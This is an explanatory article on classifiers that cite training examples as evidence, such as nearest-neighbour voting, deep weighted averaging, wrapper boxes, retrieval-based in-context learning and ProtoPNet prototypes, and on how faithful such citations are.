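# Classifiers That Cite Training Examples as Evidence, and How Far to Trust Them

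## What it means for a classifier to cite its training examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. Some classifiers also show a few past cases as support for each answer. Suppose a dermatologist runs a photograph of a mole through one of these programs. The screen shows the word "malignant" and, underneath, five older photographs of other patients' lesions, each with the diagnosis from that patient's file: four malignant, one benign. The dermatologist then has to judge how strongly the five photographs support the program's answer.

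The makers of a classifier build it from past inputs, called its training data. A training example is one of these inputs together with its label, the category that someone assigned to it. For a mole, the label might be a pathologist's finding. A cited example is a training example that the classifier presents as support for a prediction.

To find training photographs similar to the new one, a classifier needs a way to measure similarity. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly, because a small shift of the camera changes nearly every pixel. Most current systems instead use a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights that are tuned during training until the outputs match the labels. Partway through its calculation, the network converts the picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called an embedding. The system treats two pictures as similar when their embeddings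 are close together. Because training shaped the embeddings to separate the labels, a dermatologist won't necessarily consider those pictures similar.

In a nearest-neighbour vote, the program finds the stored examples nearest to the new input, say five, and outputs their most common label. If four of the five are labelled "malignant", it outputs "malignant". Any classifier that decides by such a vote is a voting classifier, and the votes may be weighted. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes a classifier in which every training label counts, weighted according to its example's distance from the new input.

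Most neural classifiers do not use stored training photographs when they classify a new one. A last layer of weights turns the embedding directly into a score for each label. If five training photographs appear on the screen with the result, a separate program found them. A dermatologist could not tell from the screen whether the photographs were used to compute the label.

### Four claims in one sentence

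"These examples support the prediction" can mean at least four things:

- *Use*: the calculation that produced the prediction took these examples in.
- *Dependence*: without them, the prediction would have been different.
- *Resemblance*: they are like the new input.
- *Good reason*: they share with the new input the features that make the label right.

A doctor who sees five similar moles under a diagnosis will probably take all four as given. They come apart easily.

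Say the five nearest photographs were all malignant, and two hundred more malignant ones lay just behind them. The vote used those five. Delete them, and the next five move up and return the same answer, so the prediction used the cited examples without depending on them. An ordinary network shows the reverse. It opens no file of old photographs when it classifies a new one, but every training example helped to set its weights, and if a handful had been missing a borderline mole might have come out benign. (The size of such a change is the influence of the missing examples.)

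Resemblance is the easiest of the four to supply. A hospital could attach an image search to any classifier and get five convincing lookalikes for every mole, none of which had any part in the decision. A classifier can also use examples that don't resemble the image, at least as people judge resemblance. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, worked with a bird classifier that compares parts of each photograph with prototypes, stored vectors that usually stand for pieces of training images. When they swapped in prototypes taken from pictures of cars, the classifier still got 85% of its answers right. The comparisons with car parts do produce the species name, but nobody would accept them as grounds for identifying a bird.

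Training examples may give poor support for a prediction even when they are identical to the case being classified. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, quotes an explanation of a prediction about reoffending, which said that the training set held ten people identical to the defendant and that six of them had reoffended. These people were identical only in their recorded features, and people who share those features go on to do different things. In an earlier experiment by Dodge and colleagues, explanations of this type contradicted the predictions they were meant to support for 16% of the test data, because fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted label.

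The remaining case is worrying because the classifier used the cited examples, and they resemble the input, but they are still bad evidence for the label. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes a model that learned from real patient data that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Suppose a nearest-neighbour vote over such records labels an asthmatic with pneumonia "low risk" and cites five asthmatics who survived. The vote used those five records, and its result might well have been different if the archive had held no asthmatics. The five closely resemble the patient, but they are a terrible reason to send the patient home, because asthma does not protect anybody from pneumonia. The pattern is a spurious correlation, which means that a feature goes with a label in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere.

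Researchers made similar distinctions well before neural networks became dominant. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, borrow from an older review the distinction between transparency, which is explaining how a system reached its answer, and justification, which is explaining why the answer is good. Use and dependence fall under transparency, and good reason falls under justification. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reports what the prediction depended on, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction about reoffending along with an account of the model's reasoning, and write that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case. Five similar images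 returned by a search could easily be a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

### Deciding by examples and finding them afterwards

Artificial intelligence researchers began working on deciding by precedent in the early 1980s, under the name case-based reasoning. A case-based system retrieves past problems similar to the new one, reuses their solutions, revises the result where it does not fit, and retains the new case for next time. It needs no extra step to explain its answer, since it can show the cases it retrieved. Some medical software still works this way, such as *CogCBR*, which screens for neurodegenerative disease from the way people walk and uses the retrieved cases as its explanation.

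The weak point was always the measure of similarity, which neural networks could help with. Keane and Kenny trace combinations of neural networks and example-based methods back to 1989. The first of what they call twin systems appeared ten years later. In a twin system, the network makes the prediction and a separate nearest-neighbour search over the same data supplies the examples. In their illustration, a network predicts the price of a house, and the search uses the network's weighting of features such as size and location to return houses that sold for about that much. Out of 1,102 search results, they found 34 papers on true twin systems, describing 21 different systems. Later researchers were often unaware of the earlier work.

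Also in 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed using the activity of a network's hidden units for each case as the features for a nearest-neighbour search. The mole photograph's embedding is the same idea two decades later. The proposal left open whether the search would accompany the network's decision, as in a twin, or replace it.

*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) keeps a trained language model's embeddings but hands the final decision to a nearest-neighbour vote or another simple method whose every output can be traced to known training examples. On two tasks, detecting toxic language and judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy stayed close to that of the original models. Between 12% and 27% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and some of those favoured the simple method. Su, Li and Lease specify that the citations explain the new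 classifier, which can disagree with the original network. If a hospital kept using the original network's verdicts and printed the vote's neighbours beside them, it would be explaining one model's decisions with examples used by another.

A second problem is that, even when the vote does decide, a program may count more examples than it shows. Suppose twenty neighbours vote and "malignant" wins by eleven to nine, but the screen has room for only the nearest five, of which two are malignant. The dermatologist then sees three benign moles and two malignant ones under the word "malignant". Su and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness, simplicity and accuracy. Showing every voter is faithful but may overwhelm the reader. Showing only some of the voters is simpler but partly unfaithful. Letting only a few examples vote, and showing them all, is both faithful and simple but may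 be less accurate.

Classifiers can cite training examples in two ways, usually called "interpretable by design" and "post-hoc". A by-design system uses the cited examples to make its decision. Post-hoc attribution estimates, after the classifier has decided, which training examples mattered to the decision.

### The argument over which to trust

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for building interpretability into models. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, she argues, the original would be unnecessary, so an explanation of a model we still need must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its user can't tell which cases those are.

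Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produces them. A model of reoffending might use age and criminal history but not race. Because both features are correlated with race in the data Rudin considers, an imitation built on race could still match most of the model's outputs. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She also argues that opaque models offer little advantage. When data come as a table of meaningful features, simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones, and a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. For more complex domains, she lists case-based reasoning among the acceptable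 designs.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) note in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that post-hoc methods work on a model that already exists, which is what a court needs after something has gone wrong, and that these methods cannot make the model less accurate. Many organisations also have no real choice but to use them, because they buy a general-purpose network and lack the staff to design an interpretable one.

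Jacovi and Goldberg argue that interpretability "by design" is only a claim until someone verifies it with the same tests that post-hoc methods face. Their cautionary example is attention, a component of language models that gives each part of the input a numerical weight. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect what the model does. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to models in which only one component is designed to be interpretable and sits on top of an ordinary network that nobody can interpret. They include prototype networks, the type of model used in the bird classifier with its car parts.

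When a classifier votes over embeddings, anyone can check the count, but nobody can say in words why the network placed one mole next to another. Sokol and Vogt (2023) make the general point in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* with a short linear formula, which is as transparent as a model can be but stops being interpretable once its inputs are complex embeddings. For them, what matters is whether an explanation's information comes from the model itself or from a stand-in, and they doubt that the debate should be about when the explanation is produced. An explanation read directly off a decision tree is true of the tree even if a separate program extracts it a week later.

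Rudin's proof that explanations must be wrong seems to apply only to explanations that imitate the classifier. It does not apply when someone deletes five training examples, retrains the network and reports that the verdict changed. The change is a fact about the training procedure, even if finding it takes a lot of computation. Showing all the voters in a voting classifier fully establishes that it used those examples, but leaves open whether the verdict depended on them, whether they resemble the new case, and whether they are a good reason for the verdict.

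The same sorting helps with newer and much larger systems. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, presents a language model with eight billion weights that traces each output to words in the input, human-readable concepts and training data. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, which is decent evidence that interpretability doesn't have to reduce performance greatly. The concepts are part of the model's computation, and their contributions add up exactly to the output. The paper describes the step to training data as retrieving similar data, which on its face is a claim of resemblance, although the model is by-design in other respects.

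### Explanations with no data behind them

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, raise a different worry, that an explanation may not rest on any past case. They study counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would alter its label. For example, an explanation might say that a mole would have been labelled "benign" had it been two millimetres narrower. A program invents the narrower mole and runs the classifier on it. A classifier has to return a label for every possible input, including inputs far from anything in its training data, so the "benign" label may be an artefact of how the classifier handles a region with no training examples. The paper illustrates this with a classifier that labelled a small pocket red inside a blue region, although the pocket contained no red training examples.

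Laugel and colleagues test whether a counterfactual is justified by looking for a path to it from a training example. A training example *a* justifies a made-up input *e* if the classifier labels *a* correctly and gives the same label to *e* and every point along some continuous route between them. In practice, they replace the route with a chain of sampled points, each within a small distance of the next. Across four datasets, 29% to 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The risk of landing on one was lower than that range suggests. When they ran three existing methods on the riskier cases, 63% to 70% of the explanations were justified on the worst dataset and 94% to 98% on the data about reoffending.

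A classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example has no unjustified counterfactuals. An input's nearest example stays the nearest at every point on the straight line between them, so the label never changes along that line.

Cited examples are real cases, so they cannot be artefacts in this sense, but the prediction they are cited for can be. A mole unlike anything in the archive still has five nearest photographs, and an ordinary network will still score it. One way to check whether the archive has any bearing on the new mole is to look for a path joining it to a correctly classified old one. Passing this test shows little, though, since the asthmatic with pneumonia would pass easily. The model's answer stays the same all the way from that patient to the asthmatics who survived.

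## Building a classifier that votes with its training examples

The procedure for building a voting classifier is short. For an archive of mole photographs, it goes like this:

1. Train a network to produce embeddings, or take one that somebody else has trained.
2. Run every photograph in the archive through the network once. Store each embedding with its label and a note of which photograph it came from.
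3. When a new photograph arrives, embed it in the same way and measure its distance to the stored embeddings.
4. Turn the distances into weights, add up the weights behind each label, and output the label with the largest total.
5. Show the photographs that voted, with their labels and weights.

Most of the computing happens before the first patient arrives. For an archive of about a million pictures, one large matrix multiplication gives all the distances. An archive of billions needs an index, which finds the nearest entries without checking every one but may miss a few. The vote uses only the stored numbers, but the hospital also has to keep the photographs because a dermatologist can't interpret a list of numbers.

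The usual distances between two embeddings are the straight-line distance and the cosine distance, which compares only the embeddings' directions. Choosing the weights takes more thought than choosing the distance.

### Turning distances into votes

Suppose five stored moles vote on a new one, and each vote has the weight exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the straight-line distance between the stored mole's embedding and the new mole's. The weight is 1 when the embeddings are identical and shrinks quickly as the distance grows.

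| Label of stored mole | Squared distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| Malignant | 0.3 | 0.741 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| Benign | 1.2 | 0.301 |
| Malignant | 2.0 | 0.135 |

The three malignant moles have a combined weight of 1.781 out of 2.689, so "malignant" gets a share of 0.66. With equal votes, its share would be three out of five, or 0.60. The two nearest moles supply over 90% of the malignant weight, and the fifth has very little weight.

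The share depends only on the differences between the squared distances. If we add 5 to every squared distance, so that the new mole is far from everything in the archive, each weight shrinks by the same factor of about 148. "Malignant" still gets 0.66, but the total weight drops from 2.69 to 0.018. A system can use a low total as a warning sign.

In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) compared several weighting rules on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Copying the label of the nearest photograph gave the right answer for 81.1% of held-out pictures. Giving several neighbours equal votes raised that to 83.2%, and the best weighting rules reached 83.6%, a further gain of less than half a percentage point.

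The weighting rule mattered more as the number of voters grew. With three established rules, accuracy fell as more neighbours were added, because distant neighbours kept too much weight. Geirhos and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the order of the neighbours and sets each weight to 1/(2 + rank). With this rule, accuracy rises with more voters and then levels off. Counting the nearest mole as rank zero, the five moles would have weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, and "malignant" would get 0.69. The nearest photograph always has the same weight, however little it resembles the new one, which is a drawback for anyone reading the screen.

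### Training the embedding for the vote

The weight exp(−*d*²) comes from *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, in which Card, Zhang and Smith adapt an old statistical method to neural networks. The method, Nadaraya–Watson regression, originally predicted numbers, such as the price of a house from its floor area. Ideally one would average the prices of all houses with exactly that floor area. The data may not contain any, so the method averages over every house and gives less weight to those whose floor area is further off:

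predicted price = Σ *yᵢ* *K*(*x*, *xᵢ*) ÷ Σ *K*(*x*, *xᵢ*)

Here *x* is the floor area of the new house, *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the floor area and price of house *i*, and *K*, the kernel, is the function that sets the weights. To predict a category instead, we replace each price with 1 if the example has label *k* and 0 otherwise. The average for each label is then between 0 and 1, and the averages for all the labels add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

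This works badly on raw photographs. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 numbers, and training examples are so sparse in a space with that many dimensions that "near" means very little. Card, Zhang and Smith therefore measure distance between embeddings.

An ordinary network turns its scores for the labels into probabilities with a formula called the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. They remove the softmax and put a kernel vote in its place:

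P(label *k*) = (sum of *w* over training examples labelled *k*) ÷ (sum of *w* over all training examples)

*w* = exp(−*d*² / 2σ)

The constant σ controls how fast the weights shrink with distance. Users of kernel methods normally have to tune it, but here it stays fixed at ½, which simplifies the weight to exp(−*d*²), and the network adapts to it during training. If a faster decline would work better, training can spread the embeddings further apart.

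Training uses minibatches, which are small random groups of examples, and predicts each example's label by a vote of the others in its group. Computing the distance from an example to all the others in the training set would be far too slow, because the distances change whenever the network does and each step would have to recompute them. An example can't vote on itself, since its distance from itself is zero and it would always support its own label.

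The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the share of the vote that went to the correct label. If the new mole in the table was malignant, the penalty would be −ln 0.66, or about 0.41. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, which moves malignant moles closer to each other and further from benign ones. A group needs at least two examples of any label it contains, because a lone example would get no votes for its correct label and its penalty would be infinite.

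After training, the whole training set votes on each new case, not just a small group.

A kernel vote can be nearly as accurate as a softmax. Card, Zhang and Smith trained matched pairs of networks, one with each, on nine datasets of tables, images and text. On eight of them, the kernel vote's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the softmax's. For example, it scored 0.897 against 0.898 on small colour photographs and 0.866 against 0.869 on sorting programming questions into 20 topics. The gap was larger on Covertype, a tabular dataset with seven categories, where the kernel vote scored 0.760 against 0.774.

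The probabilities were also about as trustworthy, though not on every dataset. On Covertype and a set of consumer loans, the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency was twice as large for the kernel vote, but still only 0.010 and 0.014. The networks were all small by current standards, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the match holds for much larger ones.

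Training took about 50% longer per pass through the data. Most of the extra time goes to embedding the whole training set after each pass to check progress, so the total should rarely be more than double. A kernel vote also lets the designer choose the length of the embedding. With only two numbers per example, one can plot the entire training set and see where a new case lands. On pictures of clothing, using two numbers reduced accuracy slightly, but it put all the footwear in one region and shirts among similar garments.

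### Voting at every layer

A network builds its embedding in stages called layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Early layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and later ones respond to whole objects. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) hold a vote at every layer instead of only at the end.

The method starts with an ordinary trained network and does not change its weights. It records the output of each layer for every training example. For a new input, it searches each layer separately for the 75 training examples with the most similar output. For each possible label, it then counts how many of these neighbours, across all layers, have a different label.

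Papernot and McDaniel then compare that count with the counts for a few hundred held-out examples of known label, which gives a score for how well supported each label is. The method outputs the label with the best score. A label with fewer disagreeing neighbours never scores worse, so the winner, apart from ties, is the label with the most neighbours across all layers. For a network with four layers, that is a majority vote of 300 neighbours. The held-out examples affect only how much trust the answer deserves.

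The same training example can vote at several layers, and it is useful to know which. In Papernot and McDaniel's illustration, someone alters a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, but the network labels it a school bus. The photograph's neighbours at the early layers are still pandas, and school buses outnumber them at later layers. A classifier that used only the last layer's votes would cite only school buses.

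Accuracy barely changed on three image tasks, going from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. But the system needs more storage and searching. The first layers can output tens of thousands of numbers per picture, which the system has to keep for every training example. To search them quickly, Papernot and McDaniel use hashing functions that tend to put similar lists of numbers in the same bucket, so that only one bucket needs a careful search. The explanation is also bulkier, with seventy-five neighbours at each layer, which is too many to read. A picture that is similar at an early layer may share only a background colour with the new one.

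### Replacing the last step of a finished network

If the hospital already owns a trained network, wrapper boxes are the cheapest way to add a vote. Su and colleagues took the embeddings from the network's last internal representation, the one from which the final scores would normally come, and tried three simple classifiers on them:

- *Nearest neighbours*: the five closest training examples vote, with equal weight.
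- *Decision tree*: a short series of threshold questions about the numbers in the embedding sorts every training example into one of several groups. A new input goes through the same questions, and the majority label of the group it lands in decides.
- *Cluster centres*: an algorithm divides the training set into as many clusters as there are labels. A new input takes the majority label of the cluster whose centre is nearest.

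The toxic-language dataset, ToxiGen, contains machine-written statements about groups of people, which human raters marked as toxic or benign. The sentence pairs come from e-SNLI, and in each pair one sentence may or may not follow from the other. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each simple classifier replaced the last step of three language models.

| | BART, ToxiGen | DeBERTa, ToxiGen | Flan-T5, ToxiGen | BART, e-SNLI | DeBERTa, e-SNLI | Flan-T5, e-SNLI |
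|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy (%) | 80.85 | 82.77 | 81.38 | 90.28 | 91.75 | 90.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | +0.74 | +0.96 | 0.00 | +0.11 | −0.77 | −0.62 |
| Decision tree | +0.32 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.92 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| Cluster centres | −0.96 | −0.53 | −0.21 | −2.82 | −0.84 | −0.12 |

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every case except one result for cluster centres. But on ToxiGen, where benign statements outnumber toxic ones by about three to one, the classifiers built on DeBERTa missed more of the toxic statements. The decision tree lost only 0.22 points of accuracy because it raised fewer false alarms, but the share of toxic statements it caught fell by 11.87 percentage points. With nearest neighbours, that share fell by 5.63 points. Such misses matter much more to a moderator, or to a doctor looking for cancer, than the change in accuracy suggests,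 so anyone replacing a network's last step should check each label separately.

Cluster centres do surprisingly well for such a crude method. On ToxiGen, they reduce 6,980 training statements to two points. With DeBERTa's embeddings, one cluster contained 5,154 benign statements and 26 toxic ones, and the other contained 1,671 toxic and 129 benign. Accuracy survives this reduction because the network has already separated the labels almost completely, and the vote mostly reproduces that separation.

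The three methods also differ a lot in how useful their citations are. The five neighbours are specific to the new statement, while with cluster centres the same five thousand statements are behind every "benign" verdict.

Su and colleagues also tried nearest-neighbour voting on the embeddings of four general-purpose language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, without training the models further. On ToxiGen, voting was right 77% to 82% of the time, while the models alone, given only an instruction, were right 56% to 72% of the time. Voting had an advantage in this comparison because it used thousands of labelled examples and the models alone were given none.

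Voting directly on the embeddings could work badly, so they first fitted a standard linear classifier and used its scores as the new embedding. Two statements then count as similar if the linear classifier scores them alike, even if they have nothing else in common. This makes the cited training examples weaker evidence than the word "neighbour" implies.

### A memory that can be edited

In an ordinary network, the effect of each training example is spread over millions of weights, and nobody can cleanly remove it. A voting classifier keeps its examples in a list. Geirhos and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a large image classifier to exploit this difference. They use an existing network, DinoV2, which was trained on unlabelled images, and don't train it further. All of the system's information about categories is in a database of embeddings and labels, which they call a visual memory.

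The classifier can be taught a new category by adding examples to its memory. Geirhos and colleagues added pictures from 64 categories that ImageNet does not include, and the classifier was right on about 87% of new pictures from those categories. Its accuracy on the original 1,000 categories changed by at most 0.04 percentage points. An ordinary classifier would have needed retraining, which can damage what it learned before. A dermatology archive could add a newly recognised condition the same way, provided the frozen network already separates it from the others. A few pictures may be enough to begin with. When the researchers added a single "newly discovered" species to a memory of 9,999 others, accuracy on that species rose substantially after 5 to 10 photographs.

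Deleting an example is just as simple. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital removes the entry, and the photograph no longer counts in any vote. But if the photograph was also used to train the network that computes the embeddings, it still affects every distance.

Finding bad entries in the memory also takes little compute. Geirhos and colleagues classified each ImageNet training picture by a vote of its neighbours among the others, and recorded which neighbours kept contributing to wrong answers. Reducing the weight of those neighbours raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%. The equivalent test on an ordinary network would mean training it 1.28 million times, leaving out one picture each time.

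This design is less accurate than the standard alternative, which trains a single layer of weights on top of the same frozen network. That layer gets 86.3% on ImageNet, nearly three points more than the vote. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the vote got 58.8% and the trained layer got 71.3%, although the vote did slightly better on sketches. Deep weighted averaging and wrapper boxes lost much less accuracy, most likely because their embeddings had been trained on the labels they were predicting, while DinoV2's had not. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it suggests that training an embedding on the task makes the vote more accurate and the classifier harder to extend.

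Error kept falling as the memory grew to around a billion pictures, and a small network with 1.28 million entries in memory did about as well as a network fourteen times larger with 70,000. The billion pictures lacked suitable labels, so another large network labeled them. The label on a picture cited from that memory is therefore a network's guess, which is much weaker evidence than a pathologist's finding. A system that uses both kinds of label should mark which came from a network and which from a pathologist.

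### Showing the cases to a language model

Geirhos and colleagues got their best ImageNet result by replacing the vote with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that accepts both images and text. They retrieved the 50 nearest pictures, gave them to Gemini with their labels, and asked it to label the new picture. Gemini was right 88.5% of the time, more often than the vote or the trained layer. Without the retrieved pictures, its accuracy was 69.6%.

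Many current systems search for similar past cases, put them in a prompt with their labels, and have a language model label the new case. The model uses these examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

In a vote, a label only determines which total its example's weight is added to. A language model processes the labels as words in its prompt, combining them with everything it learned in training about those words and the subject. This isn't a vote, because no step in the calculation has to count the labels. The answer may follow the majority of the examples, or it may be the same whatever their labels are.

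Researchers can check whether a model uses the labels by changing them. Suppose a hospital swapped "malignant" and "benign" on every photograph in its archive. A vote that was right 90% of the time would then be right 10% of the time, while the accuracy of a model that ignored the labels would not change.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran this test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and the results fit neither pattern. One task was to say whether a film review was positive or negative. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was right 90.4% of the time with no examples, 92.5% with eight correctly labelled ones, and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, which is about chance. Krishna Kumar also reports that the rate at which models overrode the meaning of the labels was exactly zero, but it would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both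 the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The test used randomly selected examples, and ones closely similar to the review being classified might have had more effect.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave language models retrieved examples to help them sort political texts into categories. Retrieval helped a great deal with sentences from party manifestos and reports of political violence in Pakistan, two of the three tasks. A simple vote of the same retrieved examples, without the language model, recovered 74% to 93% of that improvement, so most of what retrieval added was already in the examples' labels.

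To test whether the models were simply voting with the retrieved labels, Mishra and colleagues kept the retrieved texts but reassigned their labels. The prompt still contained the original written definitions of the categories. They measured agreement with the original labels by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On the manifestos, the score fell from 0.551 to 0.466 for Mistral-7B, a small model, and from 0.570 to 0.543 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Both models had the same cases with the same altered labels, so a vote would have changed both scores by the same amount. On the reports of violence, the new labels lowered the scores much more, from 0.774 to 0.455 for Mistral and from 0.806 to 0.430 for Llama. The influence of the labels seems to depend on both the model and the task.

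Models also depart from the retrieved cases when nobody has altered the labels. In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with a distance-weighted vote on 19 tabular datasets, from medical records to car evaluations. The models and the vote used the same eight retrieved cases. The vote had the highest average accuracy, 85.5%, but its lead over the best model, Gemma3-27B, was small enough to be chance. The other three models trailed by 2 to 3.5 points. The vote had the advantage of using the exact distances, while the prompt only listed the cases in order.

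How the models compared with the vote depended on how the eight cases were split, which the averages don't show. When the cases were evenly split, three of the four models beat the vote, Gemma3-27B by 3.6 points, apparently because they used details of the cases that a count of labels misses. When five, six or seven of the eight agreed, all four models did worse than the vote, because they overruled correct majorities more often than they fixed wrong ones. The weakest model, Qwen3-8B, was almost 10 points worse than the vote when the split was five to three. A user who saw an answer that matched only three of the eight cases couldn't tell whether the model had noticed something useful or made a mistake.

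When all the cases agree, the danger is the reverse. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight short descriptions, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 0%, compared with 86% when the examples were balanced. Including one "dog" among the eight raised it to 42%. A vote among the eight "cat" examples would also have returned "cat", so these models at least match a vote when the cases are unanimous.

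However, the models reach that result differently from a vote. When Liu read out the answer forming at successive layers of a smaller Llama model, the middle layers almost always had "dog", and the last few layers replaced it with "cat". This is a problem for retrieval, because a search for similar cases will often return eight with the same label. If the archive has mislabeled them, the model may repeat the error even though it could have answered correctly without them. Most of these models were not trained as chat assistants. One that was, given the examples in its usual chat format, showed a much smaller effect.

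Larger models may follow the labels more reliably. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measures the influence of the examples separately from the influence of the label words' meanings. The two were about equal in the smallest model tested, but at 8 billion weights the meanings had only 0.73 times as much influence as the examples. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested, even those with little more than a billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks about information given in the prompt. The largest model in any of these relabelling tests had 70 billion weights, so they don't show how closely the leading commercial models follow the labels of the cases they receive.

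Extra training is another remedy. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task where the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly, and training the model on prompts that already contained examples did much better. However, this training makes citations harder to trust, because its examples also affect the model's weights, so the cases in the prompt are no longer the only labelled examples behind the answer.

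Someone who wants accuracy but also wants the retrieved cases to determine the answer could combine a vote with a language model. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest letting the vote decide whenever most of the retrieved cases agree and passing only even splits to the model. The screen would then have to show which of the two had decided. For even splits, it could truthfully show that the prompt contained these eight cases, but not that they had determined the answer.

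## Building a classifier that compares inputs with learned prototypes

When a classifier votes over whole photographs, the dermatologist has to guess what the cited moles have in common with the new one. It might be the ragged border, the colour or just the lighting. A prototype network gives a narrower citation, showing which part of the new picture matched which stored prototype and how many points each match contributed.

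Most designs of this kind build on ProtoPNet. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it to distinguish 200 bird species. A typical explanation is that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of specific clay-coloured sparrows.

### How ProtoPNet scores a picture

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An image network turns the photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with an embedding of 128 to 512 numbers at each position. These 49 patch embeddings are supposed to describe the parts of the photograph at their positions.
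2. The program measures the distance from every patch embedding to every prototype and converts it into a similarity score. Each species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in all.
3. For each prototype, the program keeps the highest of the 49 scores and discards the rest.
4. A linear layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

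The formula in the second step is

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + *ε*))

where *d* is the straight-line distance between the patch embedding and the prototype, and *ε* is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If *ε* is 0.0001, for example, the scores are:

| Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

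One close match can outweigh several loose ones. For example, a match at a squared distance of 0.01 counts for more than six matches combined at a squared distance of 1.

In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, a test bird scores 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. At the start of training, the classifier multiplies each score by 1 for the prototype's own species and by −0.5 for every other species, then adds the results for each species. If these were the only two prototypes, the clay-coloured sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 points, and Brewer's sparrow would get 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. The softmax would turn that gap into a probability of about 98% for the clay-coloured sparrow.

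The classifier keeps only the highest similarity score for each prototype, so every prototype has a best match, even in a photograph with no bird. An interface can draw a box around that match however poor it is, so it needs to show the score too. Taking the maximum also discards the match's position. A prototype of a bird's head gets the same score for matching the tail as for matching the head equally closely.

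### Tying each prototype to a photograph

Early in training, the prototypes are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any photograph. Training adjusts them together with the image network, using three penalties. The first is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong species. The second falls when each training picture has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species, and the third rises when patches are close to prototypes of other species. The training labels name only the species, not parts such as heads or wings, so nothing forces a prototype to represent a body part. People assign names like "head" afterwards, when they look at the matches.

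The next stage, projection, makes the prototypes citable. For each prototype, the program searches all training pictures of the prototype's species for the nearest patch embedding and replaces the prototype with it. Each prototype then corresponds to one patch in one photograph, which the program can show next to the new bird.

Overwriting the prototypes could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a short way and the top species' logit exceeds the runner-up's by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per species, that margin is nearly 14, which gives the runner-up a probability of about one in a million. The guarantee covers only extremely confident predictions, so a builder should measure accuracy again after overwriting the prototypes.

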